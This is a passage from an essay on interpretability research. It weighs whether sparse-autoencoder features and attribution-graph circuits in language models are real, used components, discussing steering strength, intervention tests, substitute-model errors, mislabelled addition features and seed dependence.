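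Real parts must also exist under the conditions relevant to the explanation. Features meet this requirement in one sense, because they are active while a model reads ordinary text. But steering often takes the model far outside its normal range. To change the output, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative values that never occur in normal use. For one group of features in the acronym prompt, reversing the activity had only a minor effect, and they had to use minus five times the original value. They suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism and that the rest counteracts the change. Even if they are right, steering this strong shows what a feature can do without establishing what it usually does.

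### Relevance to the behaviour

The last criterion is relevance to the phenomenon. The test of mutual manipulability requires that changing the sum changes the feature, and that changing the feature changes the answer. The features for last digits pass both parts. Ameisen and colleagues also switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured effects had the same order.

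They also made the same change in the corrected substitute and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each layer, and the effects could end up very different in size. The substitute therefore predicts a feature's effects fairly well in nearby layers but poorly in much later ones. These poor predictions violate clause (b), and correcting the substitute for a single prompt cannot fix them.

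A relevant feature can still have the wrong label. The team used only text examples at first and took the lookup feature for 6 + 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake only by plotting all 10,000 sums. Nobody can list every case for a feature related to refusing harmful requests, so a similar mistake there would be much harder to catch.

### Real units, approximations or artefacts?

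Some researchers hoped that autoencoders would find a single correct list of features. A complete list might even let them check that "a model will never lie". The results on seeds and dictionary size are strong evidence against this, at least for current methods. A better method might still find such a list, but Leask and colleagues are unsure whether one exists.

Paulo and Belrose instead regard features as a practical way to divide up a network's activity. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, features are like the stretches of nerve that neurologists test to find an injury, which are real and useful but have no special boundaries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on further tasks as one sign of a good explanation. Researchers have tested features on such tasks, including removing knowledge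 from a model, but Korznikov and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which autoencoders did poorly on them. The usefulness of features therefore needs to be checked case by case.

Some features have a much stronger claim to be real components than others, so a single verdict on all of them would be wrong about many. The most sceptical view, that features are artefacts of the method, fits "blue square" if the network never uses that combination, and it may fit some of the rare features that appear with only one seed. It doesn't fit the addition features, because other methods also point to them and they have mostly predictable effects on the answer.

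One way round the problem is to build a model whose own neurons are easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. Another language model labelled 100 of these neurons and then used the labels to classify new examples. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for neurons from an ordinary model of the same width and 61 per cent for neurons from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The sparse model's neurons clearly exist, because they are the parts it computes with. But a good label doesn't show what a neuron is for, and the approach can't explain existing ordinary models.

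### What the evidence supports

Every direction in a network's activity exists, including random ones, so it means little to say that a feature exists. A more useful claim is that the direction functions as a unit in the network. This is reasonable for features that recur across seeds, have a clear pattern of activity and agree with the results of other methods. If a feature comes from a single autoencoder and is supported only by a good label, this is a how-possibly claim, meaning that it describes only how the network might work.

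Showing that a model *uses* a feature requires an intervention on the original model, preferably of a natural size. The intervention must have effects that the graph predicted and that intervening on a random direction wouldn't produce. The addition features come close to meeting this standard. The last-digit and size paths respond separately, which is good evidence that the model uses both, although the answer of 91 shows that the details of the explanation are inaccurate.

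No published circuit for a large language model is complete, and Ameisen and colleagues don't claim that theirs are. Their graphs rely on the error corrections and also leave out inactive features, which can matter. For example, Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and it answers a question about a famous person partly because other features switch these off.

Holding attention fixed can leave the main step out of the graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer B to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.
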